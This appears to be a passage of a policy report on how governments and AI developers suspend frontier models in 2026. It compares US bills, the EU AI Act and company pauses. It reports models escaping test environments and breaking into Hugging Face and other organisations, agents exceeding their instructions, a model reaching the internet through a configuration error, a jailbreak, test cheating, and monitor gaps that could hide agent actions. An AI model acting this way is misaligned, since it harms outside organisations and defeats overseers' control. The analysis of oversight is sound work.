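Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more favourable. thezvi quotes him as calling it a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill" that improves on the FRONTIER Act in auditors' access to information. He thought it much weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, but he also gave the best argument for that weakness, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse these powers most easily. Involving a judge would make such abuse harder. The FRONTIER Act's written findings and short deadlines would also make it harder, but less reliably, because the Secretary could still stop a disfavoured company for 45 days on a preliminary view.

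Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics within days. His reply, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, said the aim was to let the department ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". That threshold is lower than imminent catastrophe and much closer to the if-then commitments that developers used to make. Cimino also promised clearer language on the role of the states. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that the company would revise the draft. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

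### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Its aim, the simplest of the bills, is to ensure that an AI system can be turned off and that someone has the authority to order it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would make rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. Companies would report incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Department of Commerce and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day.

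The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million to train at US cloud prices, if the operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. At the chip price and speed in the earlier licensing example, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, slightly below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If the price of computation halves, the same sum buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the bill's threshold, measured in operations, rises without any official deciding to raise it.

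Lieu and Moran proposed their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that they cited the break-in. The bill's trigger might not cover that kind of accident, however. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involves a system that the company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

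In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrived in January. On 18 November his party elected him to its fourth-ranking post in the House, which gives him more influence over next year's agenda.

### Reviews, charters and bans

Other proposals come closer to a licence or a prohibition. The closest to a licence is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, access to a model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days to check whether the model has serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and could extend the review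 by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before they could release the model.

The trigger is the developer's wish to release a covered model, so no danger has to come to light first. But if the government doesn't finish in time, the developer may go ahead with the release. This protects companies from an understaffed agency, but it also treats a missed deadline as approval for a step that may be irreversible. The bill doesn't restrict training. It went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence.

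Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would license whole companies. Under her framework, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, AI companies would need federal charters, renewed every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval. Federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. Congress would decide which of these larger companies may operate, but it would review each one only once a decade, far too seldom to judge particular models.

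Under the plan of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, Congress would make the political decision in the statute by declaring the risk unacceptable, so no official would weigh benefits against risks. Someone would still have to decide which systems the ban covers. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so nobody can test a training run for it, and an enforceable ban would probably need a proxy, such as the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty. The proxy would then largely determine which systems are banned, and most disputes would be about it.

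Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reported on 18 November that bans on superintelligence were gaining support in both parties. It also noted that a newly elected Michigan Democrat had called for a pause in AI development. Congress had not adopted the Sanders–Casar plan by the start of December.

In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune worked with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Ted Cruz on another bill about catastrophic risks, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported in October. The elections weakened their position because Thune will lose control of the Senate's timetable in January. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto,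 so each of these proposals needs either Donald Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Act treats a model with such capabilities as posing a systemic risk, which is roughly the danger of serious harm that could spread on a large scale. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met. Because developers plan their computation in advance, they usually have to give notice before training ends.

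The presumption puts the first burden of proof on the developer, who may argue that a particular model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can reject that argument, designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable, and raise or lower the threshold as technology changes. In these respects the EU's compute threshold is a better filter than the FRONTIER Act's.

Once a model is in this class, its developer must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at European level. This low standard suits an alert because the alert restricts nobody. It allows the Commission to demand documents and evaluate the model, either directly or through experts.

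If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may ask the developer to reduce it. It may also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses any of these requests faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Oddly, the Act applies the "serious and substantiated concern" standard only to the request to reduce the risk, which is the milder measure. For the others, it requires only that they be "necessary and appropriate". But EU institutions must also act proportionately, so a withdrawal presumably requires evidence at least as strong.

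These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. They have no equivalent of the 45-day and 90-day limits, so a restriction could last indefinitely. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. The powers are also aimed at models already on sale. The Act largely exempts research and development before that point, and a recall only works once a model has been sold.

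The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in 2025, fills part of that gap. Companies that choose to sign it must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and may proceed with development, release or use only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. This could require a company to pause a training run, but signatories write the acceptance criteria themselves. They must define measurable tiers, explain their reasoning and leave a margin of safety. The Commission's AI Office can question what they submit, but the Code sets no level of risk that it could show they have exceeded. The company imposing a risk therefore makes the first proposal about what level is acceptable, although the Commission held in 2000 that this was for the society on which the risk is imposed to decide.

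### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Broadband Breakfast, it requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, mandates incident reports, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

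None of these duties gives regulators the power to halt a training run. They produce evidence, which Casper's and Bommasani's groups both wanted from early regulation and which would be useful to a federal official with emergency powers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would replace the state duties with federal ones, so its supporters can fairly say that little information would be lost. The states object that they could not add new duties when a new danger appeared.

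### The texts side by side

The entries for the FRONTIER Act are based on its July text. Press accounts of Anthropic's draft and the AI Kill Switch Act mention no fixed length for a suspension.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for an order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of similar size, from three listed causes | Reported incident outside testing | Concern about a systemic risk |
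| Who finds the facts | Licensed verifiers and the Department of Commerce | Registered evaluators and the Department of Commerce | The company and Homeland Security | The developer, the scientific panel and the Commission |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge | Homeland Security | European Commission |
| Possible order | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Suspend the model | Slow down or shut down | Reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
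| Burden of proof | Secretary | Department of Commerce, as the party asking | Not reported | Developer on the 10^25 presumption, Commission on restrictions |
| Length | 45 days, then 90, renewable | No fixed term reported | No fixed term reported | No fixed term |
| Exit | Stated criteria met, danger past, or time up | Not reported | Not reported | Binding commitments, or the Commission relents |

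### A model that might do a billion dollars of damage

Suppose a very large US developer has completed 1.5 × 10^26 of the 3 × 10^26 operations in the training run from the licensing example. In tests on a copy of a payments network, the unfinished model breaks in on 3 of 20 attempts. Outside specialists think a similar attack on a real network would cause between $100 million and $3 billion in damage. The developer believes its containment would hold, but it cannot rule out a loss of over $1 billion.

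Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer does not have to report this within 72 hours, because nothing has escaped and nobody has stolen the weights. Its regular summary of risks from internal use is due only every three months, about the length of the whole run. The verifier is the most likely to raise the alarm, since it can ask for the test records. If it previously judged the safeguards adequate but no longer does, it must send a new report within seven days that addresses whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

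The verifier could reasonably decide either way. "Cannot exclude" is weaker than "foreseeable and material", and three successes in 20 tries against a copy do not show that the model would attack anything real. The timing of the result also matters, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. This model passed that mark weeks ago, but if the result had come in the first month, the developer could have argued that there was no frontier model to suspend yet, even though the Secretary has express power over development.

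In one possible timeline, the verifier decides that the risk is imminent and refers the case on day 3. The Secretary issues a provisional order on day 5, and training stops. The developer requests a hearing on day 15, the Secretary rules by day 45, and the provisional order expires on day 50. If new tests show that the containment reliably holds the model, the Secretary must lift the order. If they show that the model can get out, the Secretary can issue a final order, for example on day 49, that lasts until day 139 unless renewed. If the tests are inconclusive, the Secretary will struggle to write a finding that survives review, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The government can therefore pause training for about six weeks on doubt alone, but needs evidence to continue the pause.

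Ambiguous test results would count for less under Anthropic's draft. A cyberattack is one of the three causes it lists, so an evaluator who thought the risk imminent would report it to the Department of Commerce, which could go to court while training continued. The department would have to persuade a judge that a loss of over $1 billion was foreseeable and imminent, using results that its own experts consider ambiguous. The company's lawyers would point out that the model has never had access to a real network. The judge would probably refuse, and the draft would then prevent any other federal agency from suspending the run.

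The EU's rules apply if the developer plans to sell the model in Europe. The run passed 10^25 operations on its third day, so the Commission already knows about it. A developer that has signed the Code must decide whether the risk is acceptable under its own criteria. If those criteria require it to rule out damage above $1 billion, it has to stop or improve its safeguards before continuing. If they allow a 5% chance of such damage, it may be able to continue, while another signatory with the same test results but stricter criteria might have to stop.

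The Commission could ask for the results, and the scientific panel could send an alert if it learned of them. But the Commission probably could not order a halt to training, especially not in a data centre in Texas. Its strongest power would apply when the developer tried to put the finished model on the European market. That would be early enough to address the risk that criminals will use the model against a payments network, but not the risk that the model breaks into one during training.

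## What did the suspensions of 2026 show?

None of the known suspensions of 2026 was based on a law written for frontier AI. In June the US government used an export rule aimed at foreign military intelligence to force two Anthropic models out of use. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the other pauses themselves, and only one clearly followed from a threshold the company had already published.

### The June export order

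Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the US law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

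Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter imposing the order that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter named no specific weakness. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company understood the worry to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one.

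Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. The company also objected that recalling a product over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if that became the general standard. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order did badly on non-discrimination, because rival models with the same ability stayed on sale.

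The government had a better case than those tests suggest. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept that ability from Fable 5's users, so a small gap in them might have been a sign of larger gaps. Anthropic could answer that testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. That is decent evidence, but it comes from the company whose product was at stake, and it doesn't rule out a jailbreak that nobody had found yet.

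The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first. A government could base a written trigger on such a scale, as long as someone other than the developer did the scoring.

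### Export law as a way to stop a model

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either provision fits. The order covered foreign nationals of every country, while the regulation concerns only some. A customer who prompts the model receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code, so it is unclear whether anything has left the country. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It could reply that foreign developers can train a rival model on the answers (distillation). But the rules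 on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt software in machine-readable form, even though a determined engineer could reconstruct the source code from it.

Other lawyers were more sympathetic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the department a factual basis for finding a risk, but called requiring a licence worldwide on these grounds "without precedent". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

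Six days after the order, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations the decision was based on, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what the criteria for lifting the order were and who would apply them. A well-designed provisional measure would come with answers to most of these questions on the day it took effect. Two of the signatories, Obernolte and Lieu, introduced bills of their own five weeks later.

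Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that the order went through no interagency review, which Kessler said the law did not require for this kind of letter. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but insisted the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The report of the hearing includes none of the centre's findings. So the government claimed to have evaluated the risk, as precaution requires, but outsiders had no findings to examine.

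Lawmakers objected mainly to the method. Representative Jayapal worried about ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy is increasingly made through private letters to single companies. Kessler answered that more regulation does not equal more national security. A June executive order had set up a voluntary scheme under which companies can share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass it, a threat that makes the scheme only partly voluntary.

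### How the order ended

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back first because officials could vet a short list of American users. Limiting access to vetted users was milder than a complete shutdown, and the government could probably have started with it for Mythos 5.

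Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI model that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also says that the government's testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported that judgement accurately, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified taking the model away from everyone.

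The rest of the settlement went well beyond the jailbreak. In a letter described in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on standards and releases for these "and future models". Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities, and computing power for joint research. Some of this may be good policy, but the government could ask for more than the danger required, because no exit condition was public when the order began and the company negotiated while its main product was switched off.

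In a related case, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but objected to "the government picking the customers".

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then decided for each workload whether it could safely resume.

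Fortune (2026) quoted safety experts who suspected that the models had reached Critical, the upper of the two levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, at which the company was supposed to pause their development. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. A single break-in does not establish the first ability, but it might establish the second, depending on whether Hugging Face counts as hardened and the attack as new. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, only as High, and the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI.

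On 7 August the company reached a different conclusion about Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the break-in. Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls on isolation, network access and protection of the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown, and that OpenAI informed the White House voluntarily. Eleven days later a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, and the company was moving safety and alignment work into the secure environments first.

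By then OpenAI had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed the halt on 18 August, describing it in the past tense and giving no start or end date. The largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI stressed in a newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

On 18 August, OpenAI said that it wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before it restarted the large run. The large run restarted on 28 August. When OpenAI announced the restart, it said only that new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not publish a pass mark for the alignment evidence.

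OpenAI did publish some results for Astra. In a simulation based on the July evaluation, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The difference is encouraging, but how much it proves depends on the number of tests. No attempts in 20 tests, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. Astra might also have recognised the planted targets as a test, and METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol makes that hard to dismiss. And the training run that OpenAI had held back was for future versions of Astra, which might behave differently.

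### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had spent much of August strengthening the barriers between its research systems and the internet, and had designed the new controls so that no single compromise would open a way out. The company contained the incident, so its other protections had some value, but a model had still got through soon after OpenAI judged itself ready to restart.

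OpenAI announced the resulting pause on 25 September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) connected the announcement with OpenAI's disclosure a few hours earlier that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer. In one case they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. October reports of the restart were the first to tie the pause clearly to the configuration error, so for several weeks an outsider could easily have been wrong about its cause.

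OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A company can always meet a condition that depends on its own confidence, and OpenAI didn't name any safeguards that others could check for. Training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

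The evidence behind this restart was more concrete than in August. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that the agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use, so the corrected versions its maintainers have since released also helped people outside the company. The pause therefore produced evidence that training alone would not have.

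But OpenAI concluded only that the tests had turned up no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing, according to its statement in The Tribune. A difficult route might remain, and so might an easy one that the monitors would notice, so the assurance depends heavily on the monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a US nonprofit that works on AI safety, reported several vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

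OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued, then restarted its own reinforcement learning three days later. The published account of the restart describes tests and repairs but no safety case that outsiders could read.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The trigger here was how the model behaved, whereas the earlier trigger for Astra had been what the model could do. An alignment failure is a sensible reason to withhold a release, though it is harder to define in advance than a capability.

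### Anthropic drops a pledge and pauses anyway

Anthropic's original pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards combined a trigger, a measure and an exit condition. The policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed the pledge and relied on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

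At the end of July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured evaluations. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. The postponed pre-training run followed in November.

Anthropic thus stopped some of its work at least twice within nine months of dropping its pledge to do so. Nothing in 2026 tested whether the company would pause against its own wishes. The pledge was useful in that situation because employees, customers and officials could point to it. The suspensions therefore don't show that the pledge was unnecessary, though a defender of the February revision could argue that it was.

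### The political response

By September some of the companies were themselves asking for a slower pace. A public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had discussed the question, and on 12 September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI summarised his three steps as outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised to match it. Embedded evaluators would address the main weakness of the OpenAI pauses, because outsiders could see whether a paused run had really stopped and what the company knew when it restarted the run.

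Shortly after agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", and accused those who wanted a slowdown of trying to erase a large lead over China. His own administration had stopped two leading models three months earlier, so it evidently objected to a general slowdown but not to every restraint.

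On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press and other outlets, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might make later pauses easier to verify, but only if the companies let the auditor inspect training and publish its findings.

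### Written triggers and visible exits

| Suspension | What came before it | What stopped | Length | Who judged the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export order, June | Report of a jailbreak | All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | Department of Commerce |
| OpenAI research clusters, July | Hugging Face break-in | Frontier models with code or internet tools | Varied by workload | OpenAI |
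| OpenAI reinforcement learning, summer | Hugging Face break-in | Training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Astra work, August | Doubt about the Critical level | Work below the new security standard | Varied by workload | OpenAI |
| OpenAI training, September | Limited internet access by a model | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | OpenAI |
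| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Failure to stay within scope in tests | Planned public release | No end date reported | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins at three organisations | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training | Anthropic |

The August slowdown of Astra is the clearest case of a trigger written in advance. OpenAI had published its framework in 2023 and knew from the definition of Critical what to test for. It then acted before it had proof. Most of the other suspensions followed incidents, and the companies had to work out their response afterwards. OpenAI has since turned part of that experience into a standing rule, the 30-minute limit on unexplained alerts, which future staff can apply without improvising. The June order came with the least warning, because no published rule had made a jailbreak of this kind grounds for losing a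 licence.

Outsiders could check when the June order started and ended more easily than they could for any training pause. Customers noticed when the models disappeared and when they returned, though they could not check the government's evidence. When a company stops a training run, outsiders see no change, and OpenAI reported both its two-week halt and its October restart after the fact. OpenAI's terms also make checking harder, because only the company knows which models are its "latest" or "most capable" and which runs it left out. An auditor would need records of how the chips were used to verify a pause, and would need to repeat the tests to verify a restart condition.

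The record is also selective, because a company that saw the same warning signs and kept training would have had little reason to announce it. The known cases therefore cannot show how often a trigger leads to a pause. They also exclude incidents that nobody noticed. OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity after the July break-in, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of those incidents might have stayed hidden without the review.

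It is equally hard to tell whether the pauses prevented harm. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a serious accident in any two weeks of training without a pause. Then 98% of two-week pauses would be followed by no accident even if they did nothing to reduce the risk. The flaws OpenAI found in September are better evidence, because they show a specific way the pause helped.

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures, so outsiders cannot weigh them against the benefits. It expects to pause again as new problems emerge. All the completed suspensions lasted weeks rather than months, and each covered one company while its competitors kept working. A company that stops for 11 days and loses little ground to its rivals has shown that it can interrupt a run, but this is a poor guide to how it would behave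 if a government asked the whole industry to stop for a year.

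## Can the political decision be kept apart from the technical rules?

Before it resumed training on 1 October, OpenAI judged how dangerous its models were, how much danger was acceptable and which safeguards would be enough. The European Commission's scheme would instead have scientists estimate the risk and politicians decide whether to act on it, with general rules limiting the measures. Science advisers have argued since the 1980s about whether a government can keep these jobs apart. The question of whether scientists can estimate risk without making value judgements has divided philosophers of science since the 1950s.

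### Why separate them

Voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk on their behalf. If scientists make that decision instead, voters cannot remove them, and people who object to the risk can only dispute the science. A disagreement about how much risk to accept then becomes an argument about animal studies or AI test scores.

Separation also protects the experts from political pressure. A minister who wants to approve a dangerous product has less reason to pressure the scientists if he can accept their estimate and approve the product anyway, although he then has to defend the choice himself. When William Ruckelshaus took charge of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1983, it had lost much of its scientific credibility under earlier leaders. That year he insisted that risk assessment rest on "scientific evidence and scientific consensus only", according to Regulation's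 *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991).

Stable rules help companies. A developer that knows every training licence requires a security audit can arrange one months ahead. A court can check whether a rival got the same terms without rehearing the whole dispute about AI and extinction.

### The 1983 report on risk assessment

After bitter disputes over saccharin, formaldehyde and asbestos, the US Congress wanted to know whether to take risk assessment away from the agencies that regulated these substances. A committee under the US National Academy of Sciences responded in the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which advised agencies to maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and choosing what to do about it. It also advised them to publish written assessments and submit the major ones to independent scientific review.

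But the committee advised against moving the assessors into a separate institution. It thought the basic problem was a shortage of data, which a reorganisation would not fix. Assessors in a separate body would also respond more slowly to what regulators needed to know, and assessors and regulators had good reasons to talk to each other. When the committee compared the arrangements at four federal agencies, it found no clear advantage in any of them.

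The committee also acknowledged that assessment was not purely scientific. Suppose a chemical causes tumours in 20% of rats at a dose 100 times higher than people receive. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, 0.2% of people will get tumours. If it falls with the square of the dose, 0.002% will. In a population of 100 million, that means either 200,000 cases or 2,000, and the rat experiment is compatible with both.

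Someone has to choose a curve, and the National Research Council called such choices "risk assessment policy". It wanted agencies to make them in advance, in written guidelines that allowed scientifically justified exceptions. This was meant to keep the choices away from individual assessors and from managers who wanted a particular result, as the National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) explains. The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted the distinction between assessment and management in 1984 (EPA 2015) and later relied on it when writing its guidelines. A similar guideline for frontier AI could cover how to score models that cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

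### The Pfizer judgment

The best-known test of the division in a European court is *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), case T-13/99, decided by the EU Court of First Instance. It concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in animal feed in low doses to make the animals grow faster. Pfizer was its only producer. Virginiamycin is related to antibiotics that doctors use against some dangerous infections. Scientists feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and that the resistance would reach people through food, leaving doctors with one less treatment.

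Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed and sent its evidence to the EU. Its scientists admitted there was no acute threat, because Danish hospitals did not yet use the related drugs. In July 1998 the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the evidence did not justify the ban. The committee saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and thought a full risk assessment was impossible until someone had measured how much resistance passed from livestock to people. In December, ministers from the member states still banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed as an interim measure, but left four others on sale.

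Pfizer sued, arguing that the ministers had aimed at zero risk and put politics before science. In June 1999 the court's president refused to suspend the ban while the case continued, reasoning that economic interests could not outweigh public health, according to *The President of the Court of First Instance rules that economic interests* (1999), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Three years later the court upheld the ban.

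The judges split the authorities' task into two parts, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The authorities first make a scientific assessment, as thorough as the urgency allows. They then make a political choice of measure in light of the degree of risk they have set. The ministers didn't have to prove that resistance spread from animals to people. But they could not demand zero risk or act on a purely hypothetical risk, which the judges described as "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified".

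The virginiamycin case passed this test. In his 2002 analysis of the judgment, the lawyer Olivier Segnana notes that the authorities had relied on three studies to support a link, although none was conclusive. The court also accepted that resistance is virtually irreversible and that a government may want to keep a little-used antibiotic in reserve.

The ministers had gone against their own scientific committee, and the court allowed that too. The committee's members had no democratic legitimacy or political responsibilities, and the judges held that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". Weimer and Pisani read this as preserving room for political discretion within the law. But officials who depart from scientific advice must examine the case carefully and impartially, including the committee's reasoning, and say specifically why they disagree.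 Their explanation must be at a scientific level "at least commensurate" with the advice, so citing public worry is not enough.

The court held the scientists to a similar standard. A week after the committee gave its opinion, Denmark submitted a new study on live rats, and the committee replied that the study added no new information. The court refused to count that reply as a scientific opinion because the committee had given no reasons and had not followed its own procedure. The ministers would normally have needed a proper opinion before relying on the study, but the court found that they already knew enough to take it into account.

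In a parallel case about another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, the committee had given no opinion on the drug. The court accepted the ban because the authorities had good evidence about the drug's class of antibiotics. An AI regulator could reason the same way about two products built on one underlying model, but with less confidence about two models that have only their training cost in common.

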